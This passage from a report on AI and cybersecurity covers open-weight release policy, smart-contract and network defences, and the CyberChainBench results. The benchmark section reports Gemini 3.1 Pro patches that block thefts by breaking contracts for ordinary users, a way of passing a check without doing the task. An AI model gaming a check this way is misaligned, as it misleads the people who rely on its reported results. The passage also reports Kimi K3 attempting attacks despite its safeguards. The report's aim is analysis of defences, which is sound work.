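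British law doesn't require a safety test before a developer publishes weights. AISI tests models with developers' cooperation and can't block a release. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have both recognised restricting the release of frontier weights as one of the strongest available safeguards, but that neither country has a clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

China may end up with the tightest controls. On October 16, 2026, it published a draft that would add 14 technologies to its list of prohibited exports and 26 to its list of restricted ones, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious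 code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities.

Beijing's draft covers running a restricted model on servers abroad but not using it through an online service, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Its controls would therefore apply when a Chinese provider can no longer see what users do, which is where the American framework exempts domestic models.

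It isn't clear how strictly China will apply the draft. A general-purpose model that writes good code can usually write malicious code too, so a broad reading could cover most strong open-weight models. But companies already have to register some exports in advance, and by October 22 DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to publish models and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. In August, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) said the government wanted both openness and control but hadn't decided how to balance them. The registrations suggest it still wants both.

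### Comparing the options

| Option | Evidence so far | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Tests can measure dangerous abilities, but can't prove a model safe | Governments, if they can penalise the developer |
| Delayed release | Developers have done it, but nobody knows how many attacks it prevented | The developer, or its government |
| Removing dangerous training data | Weak for hacking, which relies on ordinary programming knowledge | Mainly the developer, since outsiders rarely see the data |
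| Liability | Mostly economic theory | Courts where the developer has money or property |
| Export controls | Effective on a hosted model in June 2026, but not on encryption in the 1990s | Governments, over chips and hosted services |

The release of Kimi K3 shows the limits of testing when testers have no power to act on the results. On July 23, AISI and CAISI published an assessment which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot still published the weights four days later. Testers of open models also need to consider how users could modify them. Commey describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in 2025, by training copies of it for harmful purposes.

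The delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights has varied widely. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and published the largest version 264 days later, while Moonshot waited eleven days with Kimi K3. Eleven days might be enough to fix an urgent flaw, but not to install the fix on most people's machines. Commey would end a delay when defenders reach agreed milestones, such as having tested patches, instead of on a fixed date.

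Removing dangerous training data should work better when the dangerous knowledge is confined to a small set of specialised texts. The method is poorly suited to hacking, since Anthropic's Opus 5 got better at cyber tasks without any training aimed at them. An agent can also look up missing facts online. Anthropic calls its research with AE Studio on modular training promising. This approach generally tries to keep different kinds of knowledge in separate parts of a model, so that a developer could leave out a dangerous part.

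Liability would change what a developer has to gain from a release. In Commey's model, a private laboratory maximises

U = π − χJ

where π is its profit, J is the harm to society and χ is the share of that harm it has to bear. With χ near zero, a company may publish a dangerous model because other people pay for the damage. Making it liable would raise χ, but a victim would have to show which model the attacker used, and investigators often can't even tell whether a thief used AI. A duty that applies before any harm avoids this problem. One version of a Massachusetts bill, which Anthropic endorsed, would require independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that don't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

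Courts and regulators may find it easier to reach the companies that run open models for customers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access are often in the best position to deal with misuse. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, so a lone attacker would almost certainly have to rent them or pay a hosting company. A government could require that company to check its customers even if the developer is abroad. Such checks would be less effective against misuse of smaller models, and an attacker could look for a host in a country with weaker rules.

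*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious one, because a company needs them to train the next model. An older piece in Just Security warns that controls on the weights would require developers to verify users' identities, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Chip controls avoid that problem, but they work slowly, and lone attackers can still use every model already available to download.

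## Making contracts and networks harder to attack

With those models already out, much now depends on how well the targets are defended. Owners can look for flaws and repair them before an attacker exploits them, or design a system to limit what an attacker gains from a flaw. Smart contracts need both, because many can't be repaired after launch.

### Finding the flaw before a thief does

An AI review uses the same kind of agent as the simulated attacks, but the owner gets the results. Before launch, a review costs a few dollars and the owner can still change anything. A clean result doesn't prove the contract is safe, since the best agents on EVMbench detected fewer than half of the flaws. Running several models helps, and having each one try to exploit what it finds weeds out false alarms. After launch, the owner should repeat the review whenever a stronger model appears, because attackers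 will use that model to scan the same public code.

With a bug bounty, the owner pays only for real flaws, but somebody also has to read the bad reports. The bounty platform Immunefi confirmed 37 critical flaws in November 2026, compared with six a year earlier, and payments rose from $6.1 million to $13.7 million. More people may be searching with AI, or more services may be offering bounties. Poor AI-written reports can't explain the increase, because the count includes only confirmed flaws. The figures leave out flaws that thieves found first, so they don't show whether defenders or attackers are ahead.

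*Formal verification* proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. For the lending pool described earlier, the specification might be that no loan ever exceeds 75% of the value of the borrower's security. Even if the developers had proved that their code always obeys this rule, the thief could still have robbed the pool, because the loan was within 75% of the value the contract had read from the small exchange. To catch the flaw, the developers would also have had to require a price that one trader can't easily move, and they would have needed to understand most of the problem already to think of that requirement.

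The main cost of formal verification is expert labour, and some of that work has to be repeated every time the code changes. AI models are getting good at writing proofs, so this cost will probably fall, though people will still have to decide what the contract is supposed to do.

### Breaking contracts and repairing them

CyberChainBench, which Huang and colleagues published in June 2026, tests repair as well as attack. It draws on 541 real thefts and sets agents three tasks, with 30 minutes for each case:

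- Detection: the agent gets the contract's address and has to name the type of flaw and the function that contains it.
- Exploit: the agent learns both of these and has to take as much money as the real thief did, on a copy of the blockchain.
- Patch: the agent also gets the record of the theft and has to rewrite the contract.

To check a patch, a program puts the new code into the copy and replays old transactions. The theft has to fail or earn less than 1% of what it originally did. Ordinary users' past transactions through the same function also have to work as before. Without this second check, agents could pass by making the function reject every transaction.

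| Model | Detection | Exploit | Patches that stop the theft | Patches that also preserve normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37.5% | 43.7% | 47.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.8% | 42.3% | 46.8% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.2% | 20.2% | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.6% | 36.6% | 54.0% | 7.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped nearly every theft by breaking the contract for everyone. About half of the GPT-5.5 patches that stopped a theft also broke something for ordinary users. Huang and colleagues report a best patch score of 23.4%, although one of their tables lists an older model, GPT-5.2, at 24.5% and another lists it at 17.5%.

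The gap between GPT-5.5's exploit and patch scores probably overstates how much harder patching is than exploiting. An agent gets partial credit for taking some of the money but none for a patch that nearly works, and the patch task uses a different, smaller set of cases (94, versus 200 for exploits). But a patch that passes has only been shown to stop one theft, and a slightly different attack might still work.

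Comparing two models on the same task avoids some of these problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, reached 84% of GPT-5.5's exploit score but only 32% of its patch score, and its exploit attempts cost $0.37 per case, compared with $2.39 for GPT-5.5. Having to switch from GPT-5.5 to DeepSeek would therefore hurt developers writing patches much more than attackers. Newer models have overtaken both, so this gap may have changed.

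A patch helps only if someone can install it. An upgradeable contract holds the money in one part, at a fixed address, and keeps its rules in a second part that the owner can replace. Only 153 of the 541 robbed contracts had this design, so the owners of the other 72% could not have replaced the faulty code in place.

### Limiting what a thief can take

A withdrawal limit caps how much money can leave a contract in a given time. Suppose a pool holds $10 million and pays out at most $200,000 an hour. If the team stops a thief after three hours, the thief gets at most $600,000, rather than the whole pool in one transaction. The limit has to apply to the whole pool, because a thief can open any number of accounts. It also slows honest users. Somebody with $1 million in the pool needs at least five hours to withdraw it, and in a panic they have to compete with the thief and every other depositor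 for the same $200,000 an hour.

A time delay postpones any change to the contract's rules, perhaps for two days. Users who distrust the change can leave before it takes effect, which protects them from a dishonest developer or a thief who has stolen the developer's key. However, the delay also postpones urgent repairs.

An emergency pause lets a chosen person or group freeze the contract. It is easy to build and can work within seconds if somebody is watching. During a pause, depositors can't withdraw, and borrowers may be unable to add collateral as prices fall. A pause also comes too late to stop a theft that finishes in one transaction, so it works better with a withdrawal limit, which slows the theft.

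Split signing authority requires several people to approve an action, for example three out of five. If each person's key has a 10% chance of being stolen in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least three keys is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

or just under 1%, compared with 10% for a single key. Real risks are rarely independent. The signers may use the same software or trust the same colleague, and the Binance thieves got control of more than one developer's system.

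Collecting three signatures in the middle of the night also takes time, so a service can let any one signer pause the contract and require three for everything else. But then a thief needs only one key to freeze everybody's money. If each key has the same 10% risk of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one of the five is stolen is 41%. The pause should therefore end automatically after a fixed time, and the key that starts it should not be able to move money.

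### Bringing people back in

Most of these measures depend on people whom smart contracts were meant to make unnecessary. Schneier calls smart contracts "a dumb idea" because he sees a human process as a security feature, so he would presumably consider this an improvement. DeFi supporters can reply that a pause brings back a trusted party. Whoever holds the pause key could freeze honest users' money, perhaps under government pressure, and thieves would have a reason to deceive or threaten that person.

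Many crypto services already rely on trusted parties. In November 2026, an attacker robbed Cyber, a service with a *bridge* (software that moves tokens between blockchains). According to White's *Cyber bridge exploited for almost $1 million*, the attacker created tokens on one blockchain, used them to unlock about 5.21 million tokens on another, and swapped those for ether worth about $990,000. Two South Korean exchanges then suspended deposits and withdrawals of the token. The exchanges could make it harder to sell stolen tokens there, but they couldn't undo the swap.

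An hourly limit on the tokens the bridge released could have reduced the loss without anyone having to make a decision. Limits can run automatically and give people time to use their judgement, so a service can rely on both code and people. Users still have to trust whoever sets the limit and decides when to end a pause, but a person who can only stop payments for three days has far less power than a bank.

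### A contract flaw from discovery to repair

One theft in CyberChainBench hit the token SafeMoon in March 2023. The developers had left out a check on who was using the contract's function for destroying tokens, so anyone could destroy anybody else's. The attacker could push up the token's price by destroying tokens that an exchange pool held, then sell at a profit. Huang and colleagues value the theft at $8.6 million and class the flaw as patchable.

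Suppose an honest reviewer had found the flaw first. The reviewer would have to contact the developers privately, and a lone attacker scanning the same public code could find the flaw before they replied. The developers would then have to confirm the flaw and write a fix. Even if the missing check were only one line, they would have to test that ordinary transactions still worked.

The contract is most at risk when the developers submit the fix. If the contract has a two-day delay, the new code is public for two days before it takes effect. An attacker can compare it with the old code, or have an AI model do so in minutes, and see which check the old code lacks. The developers should pause the affected function before they publish anything. They could instead exempt emergency repairs from the delay, but a thief who stole their keys could then use the same exemption.

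The repair also protects only one contract. Developers often copy one another's code, so after the fix appears, an attacker can search for other contracts with the same mistake. A lone attacker could have the advantage, because the search takes little effort and the other developers may not have heard about the flaw.

If nobody can change a vulnerable contract, users can protect their money only by withdrawing it. In December 2026, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum, warned that a cryptographic method used by Tornado Cash was no longer safe. Tornado Cash is a service that hides where coins came from. White reports in *Assume it's cooked* that it held about $491 million. The foundation told users to withdraw over the following weeks without rushing, but didn't explain the weakness or give the cost of an attack. One researcher said "well-resourced adversaries"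 could carry out practical attacks, so a lone attacker may not be able to afford one yet.

### Why finding outruns fixing

Companies can usually change their software, but they have far more flaws to deal with. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, cites VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, which counted more than 100,000 vulnerabilities recorded by researchers and companies in 2026 by mid-November. That is over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck believes that AI helped find most of them. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of vulnerabilities, a share that has hardly changed, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400 in 2026.

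Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also finds that AI is changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google's analysts counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The yearly rate is up by about two-thirds, though the analysts must be using a much stricter definition than VulnCheck. They also think attackers may find it easier to have AI study published fixes than to look for zero-days.

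A model can find flaws quickly because it can search thousands of programs at once. Somebody who knows the program then has to confirm each flaw, change the code without breaking it for users, test the change and release it. After that, everyone who runs the program has to install the new version.

The open-source part of Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how far fixing vulnerabilities can fall behind finding them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's figures in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

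| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled over those 164 days, but the backlog tripled because Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if no more reports arrived. Some of the reports are wrong, so the true backlog is smaller. Anthropic had about 32,000 more possible flaws waiting to be reviewed or reported, and it calls human review the slowest step.

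VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher assessment, based on Anthropic's public ledger, which marks only 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. The ledger gained just 15 fixes between early September and early November. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that another figure, 629, covers every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, including the 217. The 629 figure seems the better measure of repairs, although Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says it counts any patch that arrived after the report, so maintainers may have learned of some flaws from other people. Neither figure includes repairs that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft made to their own products.

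VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could attribute to Anthropic. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a similarly low rate for AI-found flaws in July. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers, but the rate would also be low if defenders had fixed the useful flaws in time. Many of these flaws have also been public for only a few months.

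The ledger also lists more than 1,600 duplicates. If some of these match reports from outside Anthropic, other people are finding the same flaws independently. A lone attacker with a similar model could find them too, so a flaw becomes more dangerous the longer it goes unpatched, even if nobody leaks the report.

### A network flaw from discovery to repair

Brotli is Google code that unpacks compressed data. In October 2026, developers disclosed a flaw in it, soon named Node2Shell. *Updating Node.js is only half the Node2Shell fix* (Heaton, 2026) explains that a specially made file or web response can crash a program that uses Brotli, expose its memory or run an attacker's code without a login.

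The developers of Node.js, which runs many web servers, released a fix on October 21, which also showed attackers where to look for the flaw. Sysdig's *Node2Shell (CVE-2026-111497)* (Claessens, 2026) reports that a working demonstration of the exploit was public within a day. On October 27, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting. CISA also urged organisations to update immediately, according to *Node2Shell*.

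Those six days favoured a lone attacker because there was no longer any need to discover anything. An attacker who couldn't adapt the public exploit could have asked a model for help, since even an open-weight model turned published fixes into exploits in the Firefox test. Node2Shell may be harder to use against some programs than others, because researchers had demonstrated full code execution on only one version of Node.js, according to The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun, Python* (2026).

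A company that updated Node.js on the first day could still be vulnerable, because Brotli is also in Python packages, Microsoft's .NET, some firewalls and other software, often as a separate copy. The company has to find every copy, since an attacker needs only one that it missed, and then wait for each supplier's fix, test it and install it. The Node.js developers no longer support versions 20, 23 and 25 and won't fix them, so companies that use those versions have to move to a newer one and may have to change their own programs first.

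Few companies patch security flaws quickly. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that Moody's, the credit-rating agency, had found that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

### The cost of hurrying

Rushed patching can itself cause problems, as the FSB warned in June. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

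The National Security Agency's outage is the only good evidence about the risks of patching. The US director of national intelligence attributed it to the rush to fix flaws that AI had found. If a well-funded security agency can break its own systems this way, a hospital with two technicians has good reason to test fixes before installing them.

A rough calculation shows why companies should rush only some security fixes. Suppose 1,000 new flaws affect a company's software in a year, and each rushed fix has a 1% chance of causing an outage. Rushing every fix would cause about ten outages a year. If attackers exploit 1.4% of the flaws, rushing only those 14 fixes would cause about one outage every seven years. The 1% risk is invented, but rushing only the fixes for exploited flaws would have a similar advantage at other values.

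The hard part is choosing which 14. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends using evidence of exploitation, the exposure of the company's own systems and the damage an attack would do. Evidence of exploitation can come too late. For example, the Node2Shell exploit was public days before CISA listed the flaw. A company can act sooner if it already knows which of its programs accept data from the internet. It can also protect itself while it tests a fix, for example by switching off the affected feature.

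### Who is left exposed

Abandoned contracts have the fewest defences. Nobody is left to pause them, respond to a reviewer or pay a bounty, and most cannot be patched. Their users can withdraw if they hear about a flaw in time. Otherwise they depend on rescuers such as SEAL, the crypto security group. SEAL was struggling to raise money in November, according to *Security Alliance’s latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave* (Harrison, 2026).

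Owners of small firms usually want to fix flaws but may not know what software they run, especially components such as the Brotli compression library. These firms lack the staff to assess thousands of flaws, so they do best with automatic updates or a supplier that patches for them. They then depend on the supplier to patch quickly, and a faulty update would also reach them automatically.

AI can create more work than it saves for the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 vulnerability reports from Anthropic. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, says that of the 34 Stenberg had assessed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor, but someone still had to read them all. Anthropic sent about 63% of its reports to maintainers without an outside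 check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every report.

Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because so many reports were arriving. This saves the volunteers time and lets others help, but attackers can read the reports before a fix exists. If a reporter underrates a serious flaw, a lone attacker could learn about it without having to find it.

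Checking reports before sending them seems to help. Cornelißen's own, much smaller project checks each finding and includes a demonstration. By Cornelißen's account, it reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. That is far above Anthropic's 12%, though the flaws may have been easier to fix. A company that uses AI to find flaws could also pay people to write and test the patches.

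CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends public money and technical help for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. It also recommends that organisations use AI to monitor their systems constantly and repair flaws quickly, but notes that the strongest results so far come from pilots and controlled tests. For old equipment that will never get another update, monitoring for unusual commands is more realistic than repairing flaws, and can be combined with the separate networks and manual controls described earlier.
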